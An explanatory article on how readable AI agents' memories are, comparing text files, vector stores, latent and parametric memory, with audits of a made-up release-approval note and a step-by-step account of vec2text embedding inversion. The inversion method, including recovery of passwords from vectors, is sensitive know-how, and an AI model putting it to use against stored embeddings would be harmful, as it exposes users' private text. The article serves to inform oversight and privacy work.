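# How Readable Are the Memories of AI Agents? Text Files, Vector Stores and Learned Memory Compared

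## What is an agent's memory, and what would make it legible?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account. Agent memory is information that the program stores in one session and can use in a later one, such as a user's preferences, the layout of a codebase or the name of the person who approves releases. Some agents keep notes in plain-text files, and some keep them in a database that looks up entries by meaning. Others save parts of the model's internal state or change the model itself. The format affects speed and cost, how much a person can find out about what the agent has retained, and how easily they can correct mistakes in it.

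### Why the model needs a memory system

A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. Ordinary use doesn't change those numbers, so nothing from a session stays in the model when the session ends. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to follow a conversation because the software around the model sends the earlier messages again with every new one. In the documentation's example, the model can continue a knock-knock joke only if the request contains the opening lines. OpenAI can also add the earlier messages to a new request automatically, but the model still receives them as input each time, and OpenAI bills for them as input.

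All of that text has to fit in the context window, which is the text a language model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". Instructions, messages, documents, the results of tool calls and the reply the model is still writing all count toward the limit, which is measured in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's current models, has a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million comes to roughly 2,500 pages. An agent that reads source code and logs all day can use that up, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. A bigger window doesn't solve the basic problem, because a new session starts with an empty one.

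A memory system is the software that carries information from one session to the next. Suppose a software company uses an agent to publish new versions of its product, and a manager tells the agent that Dana has to approve every release. The memory system writes a note, "Dana must approve releases", and stores it outside the context window. Weeks later, someone asks the agent to publish version 2.4. Because the note concerns releases, the system retrieves it and inserts it into the context window next to the request. The model receives both as input and sends Dana a message.

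Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this loop as two equations, which in words come to:

`action = model(new input, what the system reads from memory, goals)`

`new memory = update(old memory, input, action, result)`

The update step usually does more than append a line. It may summarise, remove duplicates, resolve contradictions or delete entries. The two equations also depend on each other, because the agent's actions determine what goes into memory and the contents of memory shape its next actions. One bad entry can therefore do damage for many steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, note that some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve throughout. If an agent retrieves only at the start, correcting a note halfway through a task has no effect until the next task.

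Many systems run a consolidation pass, in which a model merges, summarises or rewrites stored memories. In one such pass, the release agent writes a new note, "Dana decides what ships". This is a derived memory, a conclusion that the agent wrote from earlier memories. It goes further than its source, because someone who approves releases can stop one but doesn't necessarily choose what goes in it. When Omar takes over Dana's role, both the source note and the derived note become false. No person wrote the derived note, and it contains neither "approve" nor "release".

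### Four formats for the same note

*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats every memory as two operations. Encoding turns what the agent has observed into something stored, and decoding uses what was stored to influence the model's next output. This gives a convenient way to compare formats, and simplified versions of the paper's formulas show where each format puts the information.

Text memory holds natural language, in files or database fields, and the system pastes the relevant part into the context window.

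`output = model(weights; situation + note)`

In this format the example is a line in a file, "Dana must approve releases". Anyone who can open the file can read it.

A vector store finds entries by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The store usually keeps the source text beside the numbers, and the model receives that text.

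`entry = (note, embedding of note)`

`retrieved notes = those whose embeddings lie nearest the query's embedding`

In a vector store, the Dana note is a sentence plus an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers such as 0.12, −0.58 and 0.33. The embedding helps the agent find the note when someone asks "who signs off on version 2.4?". That question shares hardly a word with the note, but its embedding should be close to the note's. A person can't read the numbers directly, although software can sometimes reconstruct part of a text from them.

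Latent memory holds a model's internal states, such as cached attention values (the intermediate results the model computes as it reads) or memory vectors produced by a trained encoder.

`output = model(weights; situation + encode(note))`

Vector stores and latent memory both contain lists of numbers, but a vector store uses them to find a stored sentence, which the model then reads. In latent memory, the numbers go into the model in place of the sentence. The system that Zhang and colleagues built compresses a chunk of 128 tokens into 15 vectors, and they also trained a decoder that turns the vectors back into text. Without such a decoder, a person who opened the Dana note would see only numbers.

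Parametric memory changes the model's weights, or the weights of a small module added to the model.

`output = model(weights + change; situation)`

After the update, the model answers "Dana" when someone asks who approves releases, without retrieving or inserting any text. The only trace of the note is a shift spread over many numbers, so there is no entry for anyone to open.

Other authors divide memory differently. Hu and colleagues list three forms and group vector stores with text files, because both store text that people can inspect. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups cached internal states with changed weights. The four-way division suits a question about readability because it is based on what a person would find on opening the store. Real products often mix the formats. MemGPT, an early and influential system, combines text in the context window with a searchable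 record and a vector store, and Du describes such hybrids as the norm in production.

### Audit, search and correct

People who oversee agents care about this because stored state can change how an agent acts after its pre-release tests. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, point out that the safety case for an agent that resets can cover just a single episode, but that this argument fails once the past can influence the next action. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that persistent memory also undermines version control, since behaviour can change while the base model stays the same.

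Legibility is how far a person can audit, search and correct what a memory holds. These are separate abilities.

Auditing a memory means seeing everything it holds and where each item came from. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" more broadly, to mean reconstructing an agent's behaviour from trustworthy evidence, and a memory audit supplies part of that evidence. An auditor who reads the note "Dana must approve releases" also needs to know its provenance, which covers where and when it originated and who or what wrote it. A note from the head of engineering deserves more trust than one from a stranger's email. Ding and colleagues model a complete memory record with eight fields, including the content, its provenance, its permitted scope, and a link to the decisions it influenced. They observe that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.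 *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions, notes that even users who can see a store see only its contents at one moment, with no sign of what the system discarded earlier.

Searching a memory means finding everything in it on one subject. When Omar takes over from Dana, whoever corrects the memory needs to find every entry about who approves releases, including "Dana decides what ships", because a single missed entry can bring the old belief back. The agent's own retrieval can be less thorough, since the agent needs only one useful note to do its job.

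To correct a memory is to change or remove one item and nothing else. The company wants the agent to go to Omar for approval, without forgetting that Dana wrote the test suite or concluding that Omar did. But the derived note repeats the mistaken belief in other words, so fixing only the original is not enough. According to Ding and colleagues, systems usually treat an update as a local edit and rarely re-examine the summaries and other material derived from the old value.

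A format can be good at one of these and poor at another. A reader can inspect all of a long text file, but a keyword search for "approve" will miss "Dana decides what ships". A vector store may well find that note, since the meaning is close. However, it typically returns only the few nearest entries, and a list of the five best matches doesn't show whether a sixth exists. An append-only log, a record that a system adds to but never edits, is excellent for auditing and harder to correct. The system can add "Omar now approves releases", but the old line stays in the log, where a later retrieval may pick it up.

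Memory can also be deletable without being readable, so these are separate questions. Hu and colleagues note that developers can attach a memory module to a model and later remove it without changing the original weights. If one such module holds everything from a single project, removing it deletes the whole project's memory at once. But nobody can open the module and list its contents, or use the same method to remove only the information about Dana.

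The surveys broadly agree on the ranking. Han and colleagues rate memory outside the model as having the strongest support for provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. Hu and colleagues likewise recommend explicit, text-like memory where people need to trace a decision back to its source, though they also list the low readability of latent memory as an advantage because it protects privacy. These rankings describe what a format permits, and a particular product may fall well short of it. Only 27 of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined offered any way to roll back a memory's effects.

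### Reading a note is different from knowing its effect

So far, this section has covered legible content, which means a person can find out what the memory holds. A person may still be unable to tell whether a memory affects what the agent does, which is a question of legible influence. For example, someone may fully understand the note "Dana must approve releases" without knowing whether it has any effect, because the system may never retrieve it, or the model may receive it and act no differently.

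For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents and went through their memory files with them. Eleven said they couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular item. One opened an agent's memory list and found over a thousand lines. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat back what it remembered, but an agent's account of its own memory may also be unreliable. The researchers then built a tool that labels each inserted item after every turn, according to whether it shaped the result, was violated by the agent, didn't apply or had no visible effect. These labels are more useful than a bare list of notes, but a model produces them by reading the transcript, so they are informed judgements about each item's influence rather than direct measurements of it.

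A more direct method is to change the memory and see how the agent's behavior changes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent systems this way. Damaging the detailed records of past tasks usually lowered performance, but replacing condensed lessons with irrelevant text, or even with strings of meaningless symbols, often barely changed it. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replayed an agent's decisions in simulated household tasks with and without each of 2,785 candidate memories. Most hardly shifted the agent's preference among types of action, while a few shifted it strongly. All of the candidates were readable, but reading them would not have reliably identified those few.

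I would be wary of carrying those results straight over to the release agent.

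## How do file-based memories work, and what can a person see in them?

Most file-based systems automatically load a small amount of text into the context window and leave the rest on disk until the agent opens it. Anyone checking an agent's memory needs to know which text the system loads automatically, because a note that a person can read in a file may never reach the model.

### MemGPT, the early design

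*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) took this arrangement from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and disk. At the time, the first version of GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at once.

MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. Fixed instructions explain how to use the memory. A small block of text called the working context holds key facts, and the model can edit it. The remainder is a queue of recent messages, headed by a running summary of older ones. Outside the window are two databases: recall storage, which keeps every message, and archival storage, which keeps any text the model chooses to save there. In the release example, the system would work like this:

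1. The manager writes that Dana must approve releases. MemGPT puts the message in the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
2. The conversation grows until it fills about 70% of the window. The software then inserts a warning that it will soon remove old messages.
3. The model responds with a function call, a structured request that the software carries out. The call writes "Dana must approve releases" into the working context or the archive.
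4. When the window is full, the software removes a batch of messages and writes a new summary from the old summary and the messages it removed.
5. Weeks later, someone asks for version 2.4. If the note is in the working context, the model already has it. Otherwise the model has to call a search function, which returns results a page at a time.

The model chooses what to save and where, and no person approves any of these steps. If a call fails, for example because the block is full, the software returns the error so that the model can try again. The fact about Dana may end up in the working context, the archive, the message record and the summary. Correcting it in the working context leaves any other copies unchanged.

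In tests by Packer and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations when it had only a summary of them, and 92.5% when it used MemGPT, which could search the conversations themselves. MemGPT's archive search, which used embeddings, worked less well. In a test with Wikipedia articles, the right article often ranked below the first dozen results, and MemGPT often stopped before it had looked through all the results. So when an agent reports that it has no memory of something, the note may still be in its archive.

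### Letta's MemFS

Packer and Wooders went on to found Letta, a company whose agents now keep their memory in a folder of Markdown files. Markdown is plain text with a few symbols for headings and lists. Letta's *MemFS* describes the current layout, in which each memory file begins with a name and a short description. The Dana note might look like this:

```
---
name: releases
description: "Who approves releases, and how to publish one."
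---
Dana must approve releases.
```

A file's location determines whether it is loaded automatically. Files in the top-level folder go into the system prompt on every turn, as part of the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. Subfolders with their own index file, `MEMORY.md`, are not loaded automatically. The top-level `MEMORY.md` lists them, and the agent uses folder and file names to decide what to open.

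This is a recent change. In an earlier edition of Letta's *MemFS*, a folder named `system/` had the same role. Its contents loaded in full on every turn, while the agent saw only the names and descriptions of other files. Older agents still use that layout, and Letta's *Memory*, a guide for developers, still places an agent's starting memory in `system/`. An auditor therefore has to check which layout an agent uses. For example, a top-level file called `releases.md` loads in full on every turn under the new layout, but under the old one the model has to open it to see its contents.

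The agent does most of the writing, along with background helpers that review recent conversations and update the files. A user can type `/remember` followed by a fact, but the agent chooses where to put it. Users can see what the agent saved in a viewer in the desktop app or in the folder itself, according to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*. Unless someone installs an embedding index for MemFS, the agent finds notes by file name and keyword, as a person would.

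### What other tools load, and who writes it

Anthropic offers developers two ways to give an agent file-based memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes the first, in which Claude sends requests to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a folder called `/memories`, and the developer's own program carries them out. In the second, Anthropic hosts the files for agents that run on its Managed Agents service. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* calls each collection of files a memory store, which appears to the agent as a folder.

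Coding agents also read project files that people write. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads `CLAUDE.md`, and several companies' agents read `AGENTS.md`. These files typically contain build commands, naming conventions and rules such as "run the tests before committing". In Claude Code, Claude also keeps its own notes in a separate "auto memory". OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, writes dated daily notes and keeps a shorter, curated `MEMORY.md` for lasting facts, according to its *Memory overview*.

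| System | Who writes | What loads automatically | Where a person reads and edits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letta's MemFS | Mainly the agent and its background helpers | Top-level files on every turn (`system/` in older agents) | Desktop viewer or the memory folder |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude, through the developer's program | An instruction to look in the memory folder first | Wherever the developer keeps the data |
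| Managed Agents memory stores | The agent, or a developer | A short description of each store | The Claude Console or the programming interface |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` | Mainly people | Files in the working folder and the folders above it; by default, `AGENTS.md` only if no project `CLAUDE.md` exists there | Any text editor |
| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of `MEMORY.md`, whichever comes first | The `/memory` command or any text editor |
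| OpenClaw | The agent writes daily notes; a background pass writes most of `MEMORY.md` | `MEMORY.md` and a user profile at the start of a session; the last two days' notes after a reset | Any text editor |

Anthropic's memory tool doesn't load notes automatically. Claude receives an instruction to view its memory directory before doing anything else, and the developer's program returns a list of file names and sizes, two folders deep. Claude then opens whatever looks relevant. If the Dana note is in a file called `misc.txt`, Claude may never open it. The developer can also keep the "files" in a database or encrypt them, in which case a person can read only what the developer has built a way to show.

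Memory stores give a person more direct control. A developer can list all the memories in a store, and read each one in full or change it. The developer can also attach a store as read-only. A company could put its approval rules in a read-only store, so the agent could read the note about Dana but not change it.

Claude Code's auto memory has an index, `MEMORY.md`, with one line per memory, and a set of topic files that hold the detail. Claude opens a topic file only when it needs it. Each topic file has a type: facts about the user, feedback, facts about the project, or pointers to outside information. The notes stay on one computer. UT Austin's course slides *Repository memory* warn that a project rule saved this way never reaches a colleague's agent, or the same agent on a fresh copy of the project. If five developers each told their own agent about Dana, someone has to correct five sets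 of notes when Omar takes over. The slides recommend keeping project facts with the code, in a file such as `AGENTS.md`.

### Checking what the release agent remembers

Suppose the release agent runs on Claude Code, and Omar has just taken over from Dana. He could audit the agent's auto memory as follows.

First, list the files. The `/memory` command shows the instruction files and offers to open the auto memory folder. In this made-up example it contains:

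```
MEMORY.md
project_releases.md
project_planning.md
feedback_testing.md
```

A person who opens `project_releases.md` sees a few lines that give the memory's type and the time Claude last wrote to the file, followed by "Dana must approve releases." They can change "Dana" to "Omar" and save the file.

The index, `MEMORY.md`, needs the same correction because it has a line summarising the topic file, perhaps "Releases: Dana approves". Claude gets the index at the start of every conversation but the topic file only on demand, so if that line isn't corrected, each session will still start with the old information.

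A person can then search the folder for "Dana". This turns up "Dana wrote the test suite" in `feedback_testing.md`, which is still true and should stay, and "Dana decides what ships" in `project_planning.md`, which should be removed. The search finds this derived note because it happens to contain Dana's name. If the agent had written "the release manager decides what ships", the note would have been harder to find but would also have stayed true.

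Finally, the auditor confirms what the agent will read. This requires a new session, because one that is already open received its copy of the index when it began. Anthropic's `/context all` command lists the instruction files in the context window, and the interface shows messages such as "Recalled 2 memories" when Claude reads its notes. The auditor can then ask the agent to prepare a release and see whom it contacts, but one test doesn't establish that the agent will contact Omar every time.

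In other tools, a file can look right even though the edit hasn't become part of the agent's memory. Letta keeps memory in git, a program that records successive versions of files. An edit counts as memory only once someone commits it (saves it as a new version) and, for agents that Letta hosts, pushes it to the hosted copy. Until then, the edit exists only in a local file.

In OpenClaw, editing `MEMORY.md` in an outside program can stop the agent from receiving the file automatically. Whenever the agent writes to the file with its usual file tools, OpenClaw stores a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. An outside edit changes the contents but not the stored fingerprint. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, OpenClaw detects the mismatch at the agent's next write and marks the whole file as untrusted. It then leaves the file out of the automatic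 context, and later writes by the agent don't restore it. An auditor could therefore change Dana to Omar in `MEMORY.md` and find the correction still there a week later, even though the agent no longer receives any of the file at the start of a session. OpenClaw logs a warning, and the command `openclaw doctor` lists the excluded files.

The rule sensibly protects the agent from text that someone else has planted in its memory. But it fits poorly with "No hidden state", the first design principle in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, because a person can read the text of each memory, but the record that determines whether that text loads is somewhere else.

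Length causes a similar problem. When OpenClaw's `MEMORY.md` exceeds its limit, the file on disk stays whole but the model gets a shortened copy. OpenClaw has commands that compare the two sizes. An auditor who doesn't run them could easily assume, wrongly, that a line near the end of the file is in the model's copy.

Even when the right note loads, the agent may not follow it. Anthropic describes `CLAUDE.md` as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee, and OpenClaw similarly warns that a note about approval doesn't enforce it. A company that must prevent unapproved releases should block them in software, for instance with a script that runs before every publish command and stops it if Omar hasn't signed off.

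### When files become hard to read

The audit was easy because the folder had four short files, but Managed Agents allows up to 10,000 memories in one store. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Letta's *Context Repositories* states that over long use "memories inevitably become less organized". Letta supplies a clean-up helper that splits large files and merges duplicates, and is meant to leave 15 to 25 focused files. This makes the folder easier to read, but a person who relied on the old wording then has to trust the model's rewrite.

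Contradictions are harder to deal with than bulk. Claude Code combines all the applicable `CLAUDE.md` files, and no file overrides another. If a developer's personal rules say to ask Dana and the project's rules say to ask Omar, Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either. A person can read and understand both lines and still be unable to predict whom the agent will ask. Claude Code now has a command that looks for conflicting or outdated instructions and proposes edits, but someone has to run it.

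Vague wording is another problem. "Dana decides what ships" could mean that Dana chooses the features, sets the date or signs off the finished product, and it's unclear whether the rule covers an urgent security fix. For notes that affect later actions, OpenClaw advises recording when the note applies, when it expires, what the agent should avoid and whose authority it rests on. The UT Austin slides include a precise note, written after an agent and the person maintaining the course's code lost 40 minutes to a bug in how Windows handles file paths. It describes the situation that triggers the bug, what to do instead and what breaks otherwise. By that standard, the note about Dana might read "Before publishing to customers, get approval from the release manager (Dana, as of March)." Someone reading it in June would know to check whether Dana is still the release manager.

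Agents don't have to write that way, because most memory files have no schema (a fixed set of fields that every entry must include). Claude Code records a type and a time for each file, and Letta's files have a name and a description, but the body is free text. A person can't query a folder of Markdown for every approval rule that came from someone outside management, or for every note whose authority has lapsed. They have to read the notes and judge for themselves, and the notes often don't contain the answer.

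### Do people read these files?

Companies that sell other kinds of memory argue that the readability of files matters less than it seems. One of them, Zep, stores memories in a graph, a database of facts and the links between them, with dates for when each fact was true. Zep's *Markdown is not agent memory* calls the benefit of human review "mostly theoretical" because the agent writes the files and people seldom check them. An error then stays in the file, and the agent draws further conclusions from it. Zep adds that git can show who changed a line and when, but not where the fact came from or when it was true.

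Mem0, which also sells a memory service, lists seven weaknesses of file-based memory in *Your AI Agent's Memory Is Just a File?* (2026), including missing dates, contradictory notes and two agents overwriting each other's work. It suggests using files only for a single user and no more than about 200 stable memories. One of its examples, in which Bob replaces Alice as product manager, is close to the Dana case. Mem0 also points out that a wrong answer is hard to trace to one line in a 2,000-line file when nothing records who added the line or when.

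Both companies benefit if developers give up on files, and neither provides data on how often people read them. Mem0 bases the figure of 200 on its experience with customers, not on a test. Parts of the criticism are also out of date. Mem0 describes file memory as loading everything at once, but Claude Code, Letta and OpenClaw all load part of it and leave the rest for the agent to look up. Mem0 also claims that Claude Code cuts off a long `MEMORY.md` without warning. Claude Code now returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file, but the error goes to the model, so a person could miss it.

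The central claim is still plausible. The thousand-line memory list described in the *MemoSync* interviews doesn't suggest that people read these lists regularly. The complaint about missing sources is also correct for most of these tools.

Letta, which sells its own product, replies that people and agents can both use files with tools they already know. Cal Paterson, an independent developer, gives the fullest defence in *Agent memory as a file format*. He argues that systems which reduce memory to separate "facts" remove the context that made them meaningful, both for the agent and for the person reading. His format stores each memory as a page of ordinary prose, up to about 1,300 words, with a title, a summary and dates, and he advises agents to link to their sources. People can share the pages as a single archive, so that someone can review a set of memories and then verify that nobody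 has altered it.

Paterson is less convincing when he argues that irrelevant memories do no harm because a search by meaning never brings them up. That may be true of notes on other subjects, but the old note about Dana is highly relevant to a question about who approves releases, so the search would probably return it alongside the note about Omar.

Zep's objection is strongest against routine review. A company that relies on someone reading the agent's notes every week for safety should check whether anyone does. Files are more useful after something has gone wrong. If the agent sends an approval request to Dana a month after the handover, someone investigating can search the text file for "Dana" and find the relevant line within minutes. Mem0 concedes this, giving the example of a developer who finds that an agent still assumes the React framework "because line 47 says so".

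The designers of file-based systems have already adopted some of what the database companies recommend. OpenClaw uses a database alongside its Markdown files to record where memories came from, and it searches the files by meaning as well as by keyword. Paterson's format has an optional index of embeddings, which anyone can delete and rebuild from the text.

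## What does a vector store hold, and can a person read it?

Most vector stores that agents use keep each note's text beside its embedding, so a person can read the entries much like a file. It is harder to tell why a search returned one note and missed another. Some stores keep only the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a person can't read. Software can often turn them back into text, with mistakes.

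### How an entry is made

Suppose the release agent saves its notes in a vector store instead of in files. The software makes each entry in three steps:

1. It splits long text into pieces, or chunks. A codebase might become thousands of chunks, while "Dana must approve releases" is short enough to stay whole.
2. An embedding model, usually separate from the model that runs the agent, turns each piece into an embedding, also called a vector. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, explain that the embedding model first computes numbers for every token. It then averages them, or takes the numbers for one special token, to get a single vector for the whole piece.
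3. The store saves the vector with an ID, the source text and metadata such as tags and a date.

The finished entry might look like this:

```
id:         note-0417
text:       "Dana must approve releases."
embedding:  [0.12, -0.58, 0.33, ...]   (1,536 numbers)
tags:       ["releases"]
created:    2026-03-02
```

The vector has the same length however much text goes in. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small normally produces 1,536 numbers, whether the text is a four-word note or a full page. According to Letta's *Searching & Querying*, every agent on Letta's hosted service uses this model.

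### How the store ranks notes

When the agent searches, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the store looks for the entries whose vectors are most similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

`cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)`

Here *q* is the question's vector and *d* is the note's. To get q · d, the software multiplies the first number in *q* by the first in *d*, does the same for every other position, and adds the products. |q| is the length of *q*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula gives 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

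With invented vectors of only three numbers, suppose the question "Who signs off on version 2.4?" becomes (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3. The store would rank three notes like this:

| Note | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana must approve releases | (6, 3, 2) | (12 + 6 + 2) / (3 × 7) | 0.95 |
| Dana decides what ships | (2, 3, 6) | (4 + 6 + 6) / (3 × 7) | 0.76 |
| Dana wrote the test suite | (2, −1, 2) | (4 − 2 + 2) / (3 × 3) | 0.44 |

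If the store returns the best two results, the agent's model receives the text of the first two notes. Many systems scale every vector to a length of 1 in advance. The denominator of the formula is then always 1, so the system only has to compute q · d. The baseline search system in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) works this way.

The formula does not include a note's age or whether the note is still true. After Omar takes over, "Dana must approve releases" still scores 0.95 for this question. Metadata can help. Letta's search lets an agent filter results by tag or date, but the agent must first determine that a filter is needed.

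### What a person can read

Letta still offers archival memory, the searchable database that MemGPT introduced. According to Letta's *Archival memory*, an agent can add and search entries but can't easily change or delete them. A developer can list every entry, read its text, and update or delete it. The listing also includes each entry's embedding, according to Letta's *Passages*. Engram, a memory service from the database company Weaviate, also has a field for the text of each memory, according to Weaviate's *Memories*.

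A database can also record things that most memory files leave out. Turso, another database company, publishes a simple table layout for agent memory. It requires text in every entry and has columns for the task that the memory came from, how many times the agent has retrieved it, and when it last did so. If those columns were filled in, Omar could see that the agent had retrieved the Dana note 14 times, most recently yesterday. That would show that the agent had received the note, but it wouldn't prove that the note had changed what the agent did.

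As with files, size is a bigger problem than format. Letta gives the example of an agent with more than 30,000 archival memories. At that scale a person has to rely on search, which may not find every relevant entry.

An entry's vector may also not match its text. *Adding Data*, a guide to the widely used vector store Chroma, explains that a developer can supply both the text and a ready-made embedding, and that Chroma saves both as they are. A faulty program could therefore save the text "Omar must approve releases" with the embedding of some other sentence. The entry would look fine to a reader, but searches would rank it by the other sentence's meaning. An auditor can test for this by embedding the text again with the same model and comparing the result with the stored vector. The similarity should be almost exactly 1.

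If a program adds a record under an ID that already exists, Chroma ignores the new record and reports no error. A program that tried to correct the Dana note this way would appear to succeed, but the old note would remain in the store. The program has to use the update command instead.

### Why one note and not another

A reader can't tell from a similarity of 0.76 why a note got that score. In the example above, "Dana decides what ships" scored lower than the first note mainly because its third number is large, but nobody has given the third number a meaning. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of such numbers. *IMRNNs* (2026) points out that people who use standard systems can't see which aspects of meaning produced a score. The system also computes each note's vector once, before anyone asks a question, so "Dana decides what ships" has the same vector whether the question is about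 approvals, features or launch dates.

Letta gives developers a partial explanation of its search results. Its search combines a search by meaning with a keyword search, and each result shows the entry's rank in both. A developer might find that the derived note ranked 40th by meaning and matched no keywords, but the ranks wouldn't show why the search by meaning had placed it too low.

Researchers have tried to explain the scores with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that re-express a vector as a combination of a few active "features" from a large set. A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a short description of it. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) reports a test in which people saw a question, two passages and descriptions of the features active in each. They predicted with more than 90% accuracy which passage the search system would rank higher.

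In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to make the descriptions more specific. In one example, a question about Marx's theory of profit is matched to a passage about surplus value. An ordinary autoencoder produced vague features to explain the match, such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while theirs gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit". To test whether such features mattered, they removed them from the passages' vectors and recalculated the similarity. The similarity fell on all seven collections of text, and by more on average than when they removed the ordinary autoencoder's features.

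For the release agent, a tool like this might show that a question and a note both concern authority over releases. That description would be useful, but it would still be an interpretation. In the Marx example, two of the three features weren't active in the passage's own vector and appeared only after additional networks had transformed that vector to bring out the passage's main point and possible uses.

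### Stores that keep only the vectors

Chroma also lets developers save embeddings and metadata without any text, for when the documents are stored elsewhere. The coding tool Cursor used this design for its index of users' code. The company said in an early forum post, *Codebase Indexing*, that its server embedded each piece of code, saved the vector with the file's path and line numbers, and then discarded the code. A search of such an index returns a location, which the software can use to fetch the text from the user's copy.

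The text still has to be stored somewhere, because a language model can't read an ordinary search embedding in place of a sentence. If the release agent worked this way, its notes might be on a company laptop and their vectors on a provider's server. An auditor with access to the laptop could read all the notes, but one with access only to the server would see file names and numbers.

Developers also need the text to switch embedding models. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so every note has to be embedded again from its text. Letta instructs developers to export all the memories, delete them, change the model and put them back.

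Companies often choose vector-only storage for privacy. *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, an article in The Gradient, says the vectors "look to you like random numbers" when you send them. Its writers are researchers who showed that this appearance is misleading.

### Turning a vector back into text

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. The best-known method is vec2text, from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It assumes that an attacker has obtained a vector and can send any text to the embedding model that produced it. For a commercial model, anyone can do the second part by opening an account. The attacker wants the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

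`best guess = the text x that maximises cosine similarity(embed(x), stolen vector)`

Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text improves a guess step by step:

1. **Guess.** A language model that has learned from millions of texts and their embeddings writes a first guess from the stolen vector.
2. **Embed.** The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. **Compare.** The software calculates how the two vectors differ.
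4. **Correct.** A second language model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
5. **Repeat.** The software goes back to step 2 until the similarity stops rising or it reaches a set number of rounds.

Morris and colleagues show this with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country, but gave the date as 11 August 1974 and the town as Erlangen. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year and reached 0.99, but still had the wrong day and gave the town as "Egeland". The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

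Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts (about two dozen words) exactly from the embeddings of an open model called GTR-base. This took 50 rounds of correction and a search that followed several candidate guesses at once. Without the search, the rate after 50 rounds was 41%. For OpenAI's embedding model of the time, the best exact-recovery rate fell from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at about 81, although the software still recovered most of the individual words in the longer texts. In a test on short hospital notes, it recovered 89% of patients' full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. In one note, it turned "Rhona Arntson" into "Rhona Arpson".

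Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments and got nearly the same figures, 94% at 32 tokens and 8.1% at about 81. The method was also sensitive to text length, as an attack model built for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered less than 5% of 32-token texts exactly. Results on several unfamiliar kinds of text were worse than Morris and colleagues had reported. However, the same attack model recovered 36% of weak passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of strong ones, even though passwords have little meaning for an embedding to capture. An agent that saves a password in its notes could therefore expose it through the vector alone.

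### What current commercial models reveal

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (November 2026), Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on newer commercial models. They trained attack models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base as a comparison. They used 800 texts in each of five categories, each 60 to 80 characters long, or roughly one sentence. The software could correct each reconstruction up to five times. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

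| Type of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The newer models aren't necessarily safer, even though these rates are far below 92%. GTR-base, the model behind the 92% figure, reached no more than 14.8% in this test, where the attack had a tenth as many rounds, followed only one guess at a time and was tested on different texts. Under the same conditions, the attack recovered more exact text from both commercial models than from GTR-base in every category.

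The health-related texts were prompts such as "What are the symptoms of...", not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess. An agent's notes can be repetitive too. For example, "Dana must approve releases" has the same form as many other workplace rules.

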